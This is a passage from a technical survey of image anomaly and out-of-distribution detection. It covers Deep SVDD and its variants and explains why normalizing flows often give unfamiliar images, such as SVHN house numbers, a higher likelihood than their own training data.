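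The networks were small even for 2018, with two convolutional layers and 32 outputs for MNIST, and three layers and 128 outputs for CIFAR-10. The comparison included kernel SVDD and two other methods without neural networks: kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian on every training image and adds them up, and isolation forest, which measures how few random splits separate an image from the rest. There were also two neural competitors, an autoencoder and AnoGAN, which searches a GAN's output for the closest match to the test image. Averaged over the ten classes, the AUROC values were:

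| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Isolation forest | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| AnoGAN | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Deep SVDD, soft boundary | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Deep SVDD, one-class | 0.95 | 0.65 |

On digits, the one-class form was clearly the best. On photographs, it beat the other neural methods but only matched kernel SVDD and kernel density estimation. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 for birds, close to guessing, to 0.76 for ships. Kernel SVDD had a small advantage because the researchers tuned its kernel on some labelled test images.

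The two kernel methods outperformed every neural method on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues noticed that typical images of these classes share a global layout or colour, such as a truck between street and sky, and questioned whether a convolutional network, which builds its features from small areas of an image, suits them. The soft boundary may have done slightly worse than the one-class form because it allows for outliers in the training data, which had none.

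Another experiment trained the network on 780 photographs of German stop signs and tested whether it could detect signs that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The one-class form reached an AUROC of 0.80 and the autoencoder 0.79. This difference is weak evidence that the one-class form is better, because the test included only 20 altered signs and results varied by about 0.03 between training runs.

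### A low loss does not order images by density

Deep SVDD does not share the density property of kernel SVDD. It learns its map instead of using a fixed Gaussian kernel, and its objective does not require rarer images to land farther from the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove this with a function that makes the loss arbitrarily small but reverses the order of all points, so that rarer ones lie closer to the centre.

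Let the data x follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, with d greater than 2, and let the centre be c = 0. The density is highest at the origin and falls with distance from it. The function is

$$F(x) = \frac{x}{\alpha\|x\|^2}, \qquad F(0)=0$$

with a positive constant α. It keeps the direction of x but inverts its length, since ‖F(x)‖ = 1/(α‖x‖). Apart from the origin itself, a point far out, where data is rare, therefore lands closer to the centre than a point near the origin, where the density is high.

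The Deep SVDD loss, without weight decay, is the average squared distance:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(x)\|^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\|x\|^2}\right]$$

The squared length ‖x‖² is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Integrating 1/t against the density of that distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\|x\|^2}\right] = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{t^{d/2-1}e^{-t/2}}{2^{d/2}\,\Gamma(d/2)}\,dt = \frac{2^{d/2-1}\,\Gamma(d/2-1)}{2^{d/2}\,\Gamma(d/2)} = \frac{1}{d-2}$$

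where Γ is the gamma function. The last step uses Γ(d/2) = (d/2 − 1)·Γ(d/2 − 1). The loss is therefore

$$L = \frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)}$$

which tends to zero as α grows.

With d = 10 and α = 10, the loss is 0.00125. A point at distance 3 from the origin scores 1/(100 × 9) ≈ 0.0011, and a point at distance 6 scores 1/(100 × 36) ≈ 0.0003. The second point has a density about 730,000 times lower, yet the detector treats it as more familiar because its score is lower. The correctly ordered map x/α has a loss of d/α² = 0.1, which is 80 times higher. Increasing α multiplies all scores by the same factor, which lowers both losses without changing either ranking, so a falling loss is not evidence that the detector ranks images well.

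The proof shows that bad solutions with a low loss exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Abu Zaid and colleagues assume that complex networks can approximate such functions. A network with ReLU units and no biases or other offsets could not reproduce F, because doubling its input doubles its output, whereas doubling x halves F(x).

Their experiment is more direct evidence, because it used networks without biases or bounded activations. They drew data from a mixture of two Gaussians with different shapes, in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, so they knew the true density of every point. For Deep SVDD, distance from the centre was not consistently related to density in any of the four cases. In low dimensions the points looked randomly arranged, and in higher dimensions they formed separate clusters. In a flow with a constant Jacobian determinant, distance increased steadily as density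 fell, even in 128 dimensions.

### When a flow is a Deep SVDD

That contrast follows from a link between the two methods, which Abu Zaid and colleagues derive from the change-of-variables formula. Consider a flow f whose Jacobian determinant is the same for every input x and depends only on the weights W. NICE, with its additive coupling layers, is an example. As the base distribution, take a normal distribution with mean c and variance ½ in each of the D dimensions. Its density is

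$$p_Z(z) = \pi^{-D/2}\exp(-\|z-c\|^2)$$

The variance of ½ cancels the usual factor of ½ in the exponent. The negative log-likelihood of an image is then

$$-\log p(x) = \|f(x)-c\|^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\log\pi - \log\,\lvert\det J\rvert$$

Averaging over the training images and dropping the constant gives the maximum-likelihood objective:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f_W(x_i)-c\|^2 \;-\; \log\,\lvert\det J_W\rvert$$

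The first part is the one-class Deep SVDD loss. The log-determinant replaces weight decay. It prevents collapse because its negative grows without limit as f contracts the images towards c.

In the earlier example of f(x) = ax, with c = 0 and data of variance v, the Deep SVDD term is a²v. It is smallest at a = 0, where every point collapses onto the centre. The full objective, a²v − log a, is smallest at a = 1/√(2v), so it avoids collapse without restricting biases or activations.

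The constant determinant also adds the same amount to every log-likelihood, so one image is farther from c than another exactly when the flow assigns it a lower density. The function F from the counterexample changes volume by a factor of 1/(α^d‖x‖^(2d)), which varies with x, so no flow with a constant determinant can represent it.

However, the ordering follows the density that the flow has learned, which may differ from the true density. A flow also needs as many outputs as inputs, so the equivalence does not cover the usual Deep SVDD network, which compresses the image. Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by inflating the determinant to raise the likelihood. Abu Zaid and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on extreme determinants.

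### Patch SVDD, Deep SAD and OneFlow

A single centre suits whole images better than small patches. *Patch SVDD* (Yi and Yoon, 2020) scores patches of each image to locate defects on industrial products. Some patches show background and others show parts of the object, and forcing them all towards one point removes the information that tells them apart. Patch SVDD therefore trains the network to give neighbouring patches similar features and to predict the relative position of two patches from their features, instead of pulling all patches towards a centre. A new patch's score is its distance to the most similar patch in the normal training images, and the highest score in an image determines whether the image is classified as defective.

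On MVTec AD, Yi and Yoon report an average AUROC of 0.592 for the original Deep SVDD and 0.921 for Patch SVDD. Applying the one-centre loss to patches gave 0.703, replacing the centre with neighbouring patches gave 0.739, and adding the position task gave 0.921. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning better features. The final score is a nearest-neighbour distance and no longer uses a sphere. The position task helped most with objects such as cables and transistors, and less with textures such as wood, where patches look alike regardless of position.

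Deep SAD (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection), which Ruff's group published in 2019, keeps Deep SVDD's centre and uses a few labelled examples. Training moves known normal images towards the centre and known anomalies away from it, and the score is still the squared distance from the centre. Tax and Duin had already used negative examples to tighten the sphere of kernel SVDD. A hospital with some photographs of inked skin could use them as labelled anomalies, but these labels would provide no direct information about other artefacts.

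OneFlow looks for the smallest region of the original image space that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 95%. Maziarka and colleagues use a flow with a constant determinant and find the radius r that encloses 95% of its outputs. Because the flow is invertible, they can calculate the volume of the corresponding region U of images:

$$\log \mathrm{vol}(U) = \log \mathrm{vol}(B) + D\log r - \log\,\lvert\det J\rvert$$

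Here B is a ball of radius 1. Training minimises this volume. The log-determinant prevents collapse, as in maximum likelihood, but the radius replaces the average squared distance. With batches of 256 images, only the roughly 8% nearest the boundary influence each training step, so OneFlow is not trained to model the density inside it.

Maziarka and colleagues trained OneFlow on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. It flagged 92.5% of the digits, compared with 89.6% for the same flow trained by maximum likelihood. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that digits had a higher likelihood than clothing. One difference is that the determinant was constant in Maziarka and colleagues' flow, so the detector used distance alone. OneFlow did not do better with more flexible flows. In tests with one class as normal, its average AUROC on Fashion-MNIST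 was 0.92 with a NICE network but 0.77 with RealNVP, for which the volume is only estimated from random samples.

### Testing whether a detection is significant

A Deep SVDD score has no natural unit, so an inspector cannot tell from it how strong the evidence is that an image is abnormal. A p-value would give the probability that a normal image differs from other normal images at least as much as this one does. But the detector has already picked out the image for being unusual, and an ordinary test does not account for this selection, so too many false alarms come out as significant.

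In *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*, Cao, Dang and Vo (2026) calculate a p-value for a flagged image that accounts for the detector having selected it. They sum the absolute pixel differences between this image and the average of separate normal images. They model each image as a fixed signal plus Gaussian noise, and the null hypothesis is that the flagged image has the same signal as the normal ones. They calculate the p-value using only the noise patterns for which the detector would still have flagged the image.

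To find these patterns, the method varies the images along a line, with position z, and holds everything else fixed. A network of convolutions, leaky ReLU units and max-pooling is piecewise linear along this line, so on each piece the squared distance from the centre is a quadratic function of z. Solving one quadratic inequality per piece gives all the intervals in which the score exceeds the threshold. The p-value is a tail probability of a normal distribution restricted to those intervals and to values of z that leave the sign of every pixel difference unchanged.

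Cao and colleagues tested the method on five categories of MVTec AD: carpet, grid, tile, wood and zipper. They cut each image into 100 patches, trained Deep SVDD on normal patches, set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores and called a detection significant if its p-value was at most 0.05. In all five categories, the method wrongly called close to the intended 5% of the flagged normal patches significant, while ordinary p-values gave a far higher rate. The method also confirmed more real defects than a simpler valid test that considers only one piece of the line.

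If new normal patches exceed the threshold as often as the training patches did, the detector flags about five patches in every flawless image. The test then confirms 5% of those, or about one patch in every four images. The test cannot recover a defect that Deep SVDD missed, because it examines only flagged patches. Its guarantee also depends on the Gaussian noise model. Because the p-value measures differences between pixels, Cao and colleagues warn that it may not capture anomalies that change the meaning of an image.

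## Unfamiliar images that receive higher likelihood, and what flows learn from pixels

A flow trained on one collection of images often assigns higher likelihood to images from another. This effect, called likelihood inversion, pushes the AUROC of a likelihood-based detector below 0.5. For example, a flow trained on images of clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits.

### The 2018 finding

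Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a version of Glow small enough for one graphics card. They measured the likelihood it assigned to held-out images from the training collection and to images from a collection it had never seen. SVHN is the set of house-number pictures from the earlier tests. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

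| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.08 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The entire distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. The model had not simply memorised its training photographs either, since they needed 3.39 bits per dimension, almost as many as CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen.

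The same thing happened with other datasets and models. A Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave a much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and a slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also observed this inversion with a variational autoencoder, RealNVP and the autoregressive model PixelCNN.

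Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping early would not have helped either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, needing only 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. In a hospital, such a flow might accept a blank frame more readily than any photograph of skin.

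### Inversion runs one way

A Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than SVHN's house numbers. Kim and Yoon measured this asymmetry on a residual flow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), testing five pairs of datasets in both directions. The table compares their AUROC values for the plain likelihood with those that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with RealNVP. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

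| Training data (ID) | OOD data | Residual flow, Kim and Yoon | RealNVP, Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | – |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.560 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
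| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.108 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 |

The residual flow reverses the ranking in three of the ten cases, all with SVHN as the OOD dataset. Kim and Yoon also list CIFAR-10 against CelebA among the recognised failures, but its AUROC of 0.635 means the ranking is weak, not reversed. Changing the sign of the score would not fix the CIFAR-10 detector, because it would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 0.974 but lower the AUROC on CelebA to 0.365.

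On clothing and digits, RealNVP and Glow (AUROC 0.133) tend to give the unfamiliar images higher likelihood, whereas the residual flow mostly ranks the two sets correctly. The difference may come from the architecture or from how the images were prepared, since Kim and Yoon enlarged these small greyscale images and copied them into three colour channels.

A one-dimensional example shows how inversion can run one way. Suppose one data set has mean 0 and variance 1, and another has mean 0 and variance 0.25. Fit a normal distribution to each and calculate the average log-likelihood of both data sets:

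| Model fitted to | Wide data (variance 1) | Narrow data (variance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide data | −1.42 | −1.04 |
| Narrow data | −2.23 | −0.73 |

The model trained on the wide data assigns a higher likelihood to the narrow data than to its own training data, because the narrow data lie closer to the peak of its density. Many of the wide data lie far out in the tails of the model trained on the narrow data, so that model assigns them a much lower likelihood.

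Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 in this way, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the shared mean. For a version of Glow with a constant Jacobian determinant and a standard normal base density, the expected difference becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\alpha_c^2 \sum_{i}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{SVHN},i,c}-\sigma^2_{\text{CIFAR},i,c}\right)$$

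Here c runs over the three colour channels and i over the pixel positions. The factors α_c depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of a pixel value across the collection. Because α_c is squared, the weights cannot change the sign of the difference within a channel. SVHN varies less in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. This fits the failure of the five-model average.

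An experiment supports the role of variance. When the researchers reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both rose. But the researchers call the quadratic approximation crude, and the formula doesn't cover RealNVP or ordinary Glow, whose determinants vary from image to image.

### Why inversion is rare in tabular data

In tabular data, each input is a row of separate measurements, such as a patient's blood values. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained NICE flows on 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.47 and eight of the 13 competing methods were also below 0.5. Across all datasets, the flows' AUROC averaged 0.86, the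 highest of the 14 methods, compared with 0.77 for Deep SVDD. These averages are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose every method's settings by its results on the same datasets.

One of their explanations is the number of dimensions. Most ADBench datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If each value gives OOD inputs a slight advantage in log-likelihood, the advantages add up. Suppose the average advantage is 0.05 per value, with a standard deviation of 1, and the values are independent. With ten values, the total advantage averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the AUROC is about 0.44. With 3,072, it averages 154 with a standard deviation of 55, so the AUROC is about 0.003.

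Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimensionality by converting images into approximately independent components and training RealNVP on fewer and fewer of them. With CelebA as training data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.12 with 1,024 components to 0.47 with 30. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.31. When SVHN was the training data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data, it fell from 0.99 to 0.85. Using fewer components therefore moved all three AUROCs closer to 0.5, the level of chance, but did not raise either of the two that began below 0.5 above it.

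Dimension can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detect OOD images much better from 1,792 features of a pretrained network than from 3,072 pixel values. Kim and colleagues also point to correlation. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas the columns of a table often contain unrelated measurements. They measured correlation indirectly by estimating each dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data effectively vary. This was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image collections, compared with 39% to 81% of the number of features for the four tabular datasets they list as examples.

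### Simple images and compressed files

Correlated pixels also make an image easy to compress. Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file, such as a PNG. According to Kim and colleagues, Serrà's group found that simpler images, which compress to smaller files, receive higher likelihood. Serrà's group used this relation to correct the detection score.

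The link is plausible because a density model can serve as a compressor. An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable images, so an image's negative log-likelihood in bits corresponds to a code length. PNG predicts each pixel from neighbours above and to the left, and stores the prediction error. A reviewer of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues noted that the early layers of a flow do something similar.

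Collections of natural images differ in content as well as complexity. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, therefore made images whose complexity they could control. They simplified some CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging blocks of pixels and made others more complex by adding noise. They also averaged blocks of pixels in images of pure random noise, where larger blocks gave simpler images. They measured complexity by dividing the length of an image's lossless JPEG 2000 file by the image's number of dimensions.

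They tested five flow architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and examined the two terms of the log-likelihood separately. The base term, log p_Z(f(x)), rose as images became simpler in all five architectures and with both kinds of test image, which means the flows mapped simpler images closer to the origin. The log-determinant is constant in two architectures. In the other three, which include Glow and the residual flow, it also rose as images became simpler, so both terms increased the likelihood.

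Osada and colleagues propose an inequality to explain this:

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\,\bigl(1-P(B)\bigr) \le C_1\, e^{C(x)}$$

C(x) is the complexity of image x, and C₁ is a constant. B is a small ball of fixed radius ε around f(x), and P(B) is its probability under the base distribution. L limits how much f can stretch distances near x. For a simple image, the right-hand side is small. The left-hand side can be small if P(B) is large, which places f(x) in a dense region, or if L is large, which allows a large determinant. The inequality permits these outcomes but does not require both. The researchers derived it analytically only for data with a particular Gaussian distribution, and otherwise inferred it from their experiments.

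The SVHN house numbers follow this pattern only in part. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the likelihood of their CIFAR-10 Glow, the base term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as a working detector would require, but the log-determinant was higher for SVHN by enough to outweigh this difference. A version of Glow with a constant determinant also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, so removing the variable term is not enough to prevent inversion.

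Kim and Yoon changed the complexity of the SVHN house-number images directly by adding random noise. They left the ID images untouched and scored both sets with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is less than three of the 256 brightness levels, so this faint texture completely changed the ranking without making the digits hard to read.

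### How coupling layers predict pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the preference for simple images to the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. They write the layer's transformation with the shift before the scaling:

$$z_b = \bigl(x_b - m(x_a)\bigr)\odot \exp(s(x_a))$$

This is the layer described earlier, with t = −m ⊙ exp(s). Here m(x_a) can predict the hidden pixels x_b from the copied pixels x_a, and the layer multiplies the prediction error by exp(s).

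Training rewards a large s through the log-determinant, but a large s also magnifies the error, which lowers the base density. The layer can therefore only afford a large s where its predictions are accurate. If the typical error for a pixel is σ and the output goes straight to the standard normal base density, the best scale is exp(s) = 1/σ. The pixel then contributes on average

$$-\log\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

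to the log-likelihood. Halving the error adds log 2, which is one bit. If prediction errors were the only source of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10, a difference of 1.08 bits per dimension would mean that errors on house numbers were about half as large.

A checkerboard mask makes hidden pixels easy to predict because each has visible neighbours on all sides. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP with only two coupling layers on images of clothing and visualised the output of its scale and shift networks. The networks predicted hidden pixels well both for clothing and for digits, which were not in the training data. The scale was especially large in backgrounds and other areas of uniform colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. Channel masks have much the same effect because the squeeze step puts neighbouring pixels in different channels.

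The networks can also predict pixels that have no visible neighbours. One experiment showed this with a three-layer RealNVP with horizontal masks, in which each layer predicts one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly from the top half and changed the image little. The next layer then reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, even for digits, although a network trained only on clothing cannot guess the top of a digit from its bottom.

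This happened because the first layer had encoded information about the top half of the image in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation. In effect, the layers learn a method of passing an image along that works for any structured picture. The researchers suspect that this also happens with ordinary masks, but the horizontal ones make it visible.

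The final output z also retains the picture's outline. When digits were passed through the clothing model, their edges were recognisable in z and became clear after averaging over 40 draws of dequantisation noise.

### Changing the masks and the networks

If these shortcuts cause inversion, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three RealNVP models of the same size, each with eight coupling layers and a different mask. One used the checkerboard mask, one used the horizontal mask, and the third used a cycle mask they designed, which divides the image into quarters. Each layer predicts one quarter from the previous quarter, so information about a quarter must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter again.

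In another experiment, they inserted a bottleneck into the networks that compute s and t. It compresses the network's activations to a small number of values, l, and then expands them again. The networks can then no longer simply copy fine detail from input to output. Kirichenko and colleagues present the effects of both changes as histograms of likelihood instead of AUROC values, so the comparison is one of direction:

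| Change to RealNVP | Clothing against digits | CelebA faces against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
| Horizontal mask | Digits still higher on average, but ranking improved | House numbers still higher on average, but ranking improved |
| Cycle mask | Clothing higher on average | House numbers slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | Clothing much higher with l = 10 or 50 | House numbers slightly higher |

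For clothing, even a bottleneck of 100 values reversed the average order, although the likelihoods of clothing and digits overlapped more than with 50 or 10. For faces, narrower bottlenecks improved the ranking, but none of the widths tested (150, 80 and 30) gave faces the higher likelihood.

These results are good evidence that the shortcuts contribute to inversion, since the training objective and the training images stayed the same. They are weaker evidence that changing the architecture makes a usable detector. On faces, ID and OOD images still had similar likelihoods after the changes, and the standard RealNVP's AUROC had been only 0.063.

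### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood has little influence on which unseen images receive low scores. Their proof starts from any bounded density p and draws a tiny ball around each training image. The balls are small enough to hold at most half of the total probability. Inside them the density stays the same, while all the probability outside, at least one half, moves to a region of volume 1/(2c) around a few chosen OOD images. The density there is at least

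$$\frac{1/2}{1/(2c)} = c$$

Since c can be any positive number, the OOD images can have an arbitrarily high density without changing the likelihood of the training images.

This extreme model would assign zero density to most new ID images, so a test on held-out data would expose it. A mixture like the one Theis and colleagues describe avoids this problem. For example, it could combine the CIFAR-10 Glow, weighted at 99%, with a Glow trained on the house numbers in SVHN, weighted at 1%. The second Glow achieves 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN. The mixture lowers the log-likelihood of any CIFAR-10 photograph by at most 0.01 nats, which is too little to notice. It also achieves about 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN, because the 1% weight lowers the log-likelihood of a whole image by at most 4.6 nats. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect likelihood on ID data and still show severe inversion.

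Training can reach many possible solutions, and which one it finds depends on the model's inductive biases, the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure. RealNVP has the capacity to separate the collections. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two clearly. But it gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the ability to reject CelebA did not generalise to another unfamiliar collection.

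The claim that flows learn only local detail is less certain. The reviewer who drew the comparison with PNG objected that the models of Kirichenko and colleagues must have learned something about content, because they generate recognisable faces and clothes. The reviewer suggested that content might account for about 20 bits and the pixel values for 20,000. A variation of 0.1% in the pixel term would then be enough to hide the information about content.

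One of the paper's experiments supports this objection. Using a RealNVP trained on faces, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the part of z corresponding to the centre of an image with random values and ran the flow backwards, which filled the gap with a face. In the published version, they acknowledge that flows often generate images similar in content to the training data, but leave open how they do so. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that local detail dominates the likelihood, even if the flow has also learned about content.

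Coupling layers can't be the only cause of inversion, because it also occurs in residual flows, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, which have none. Osada and colleagues make this point about PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, many of them nearby, and so can exploit the same similarity between neighbouring pixels without coupling layers.

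## Why a high density does not mean a familiar image

Local pixel patterns help to explain why flows give house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training photographs. They do not settle whether a flow with a perfect fit would rank the two correctly. That depends on the argument for using density at all, which is older than flows. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, measured how novel an input is in order to judge whether to trust a neural network's output, and demonstrated the procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, attribute to this paper the density threshold that later served as a detector for flows. The rule rests on three premises:

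1. The trained model's density is close to the true density of the ID data.
2. OOD inputs fall where the true density of the ID data is low.
3. Low density marks an input as unfamiliar, whatever coordinates describe it.

The premise about where OOD inputs fall is the easiest to test, because a counterexample can be calculated by hand.

### The typical set

Suppose the ID data follow a standard normal distribution in D = 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a 32 × 32 colour photograph. The log-density is

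$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin, yet samples practically never land near it. The squared length ‖x‖² of a sample is a sum of 3,072 terms that each average 1, so a typical sample has a radius of about √3,072 ≈ 55, and about 99.7% of samples have a radius between 53.3 and 57.5. The log-density of a typical sample is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats below that of the origin.

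The reason is that the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^(D−1), which grows extremely fast with r in high dimensions. Moving from radius 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the log-density by 1,152 nats but raises the logarithm of the shell's volume by 2,129. The outer shell therefore holds about e⁹⁷⁷ times as much probability as the inner one.

The typical set consists of the points whose negative log-density is close to its average over the distribution. This average is the entropy, H(P) = −E_P[log p(x)], which measures how widely the distribution spreads. Here the entropy is 4,359 nats, and nearly all samples have a negative log-density within 120 nats of it. At the origin, where the density is highest, the negative log-density is only 2,823 nats, so the origin is far outside the typical set.

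In 2019 Nalisnick's group used this fact to explain a case of likelihood inversion, in which a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood although nobody sees them among the images it generates. Both observations make sense if the house numbers occupy a small region of high density, like the neighbourhood of the origin. A density threshold would then accept them even if the model were perfect.

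Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, found that inversion does not require a deep network. They fitted a single multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10 and used its density as the detector. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.02, or 0.03 when they fitted it to CelebA portraits instead. But a normal distribution fits photographs poorly, so this result does not show what a perfect model would do. Wang and colleagues also point out that the theorems that guarantee a narrow shell apply only to special kinds of distribution, which may not include the distribution of natural images.

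Even where a typical set exists, OOD images can lie inside it. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a Glow on images of clothing, passed OOD images through it and rescaled each output z to the typical radius of the base distribution. Running the flow backwards from the rescaled points produced pictures that still resembled the original OOD images. The researchers also doubled the contrast of the house-number images, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 then gave these images about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical likelihood therefore does not prove that an image is familiar, although an atypical one is still a reason for suspicion.

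Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set contains the sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out 100 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, but a detector based on it would flag an ordinary-looking sequence and accept 100 heads. The usual reasons for preferring the typical set, its small size and high probability, therefore apply at least as well to this new set.

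Counting heads is only one way to group the sequences. Grouped that way, 100 heads is a surprising result, and nothing sets the removed sequence apart from its neighbours. Someone who suspected a different fault, such as long runs, would group the sequences differently.

### Likelihood and entropy

The normal example is a special case of a general relation. Let P be the distribution of the ID data, Q that of the OOD data and p the model's density. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖p). With Q in place of P, the definition of this divergence gives

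$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - H(Q)$$

The same equation holds for P. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, compare the two. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

For a likelihood detector to work, the left-hand side must be positive. The first term on the right helps, because it grows as the OOD data become less like what the model has learned. The second is zero for a perfect model. But the entropies depend only on the two data sources, so training cannot change them. If the ID data have much higher entropy than the OOD data, the left-hand side can be negative.

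The one-dimensional example of wide and narrow data from the previous section illustrates this when repeated in 3,072 independent dimensions. For normal distributions with the same mean and variances v_P and v_Q, a perfect model has

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \frac{D}{2}\left(\frac{v_Q}{v_P} - 1 - \log\frac{v_Q}{v_P}\right), \qquad H(Q)-H(P) = \frac{D}{2}\log\frac{v_Q}{v_P}$$

In nats, this gives:

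| Data | KL(Q‖p) | KL(P‖p) | H(Q) − H(P) | Advantage of ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID variance 1, OOD variance 0.25 | 977 | 0 | −2,129 | −1,152 |
| ID variance 0.25, OOD variance 1 | 2,479 | 0 | 2,129 | 4,608 |

When the ID data are wide, even a perfect model gives the OOD data a log-density 1,152 nats higher than the ID data. When the ID data are narrow, the divergence and the entropy difference both favour the ID data. The divergence is positive in both cases, but the entropy difference changes sign, so the OOD data score higher only when the ID data are wide.

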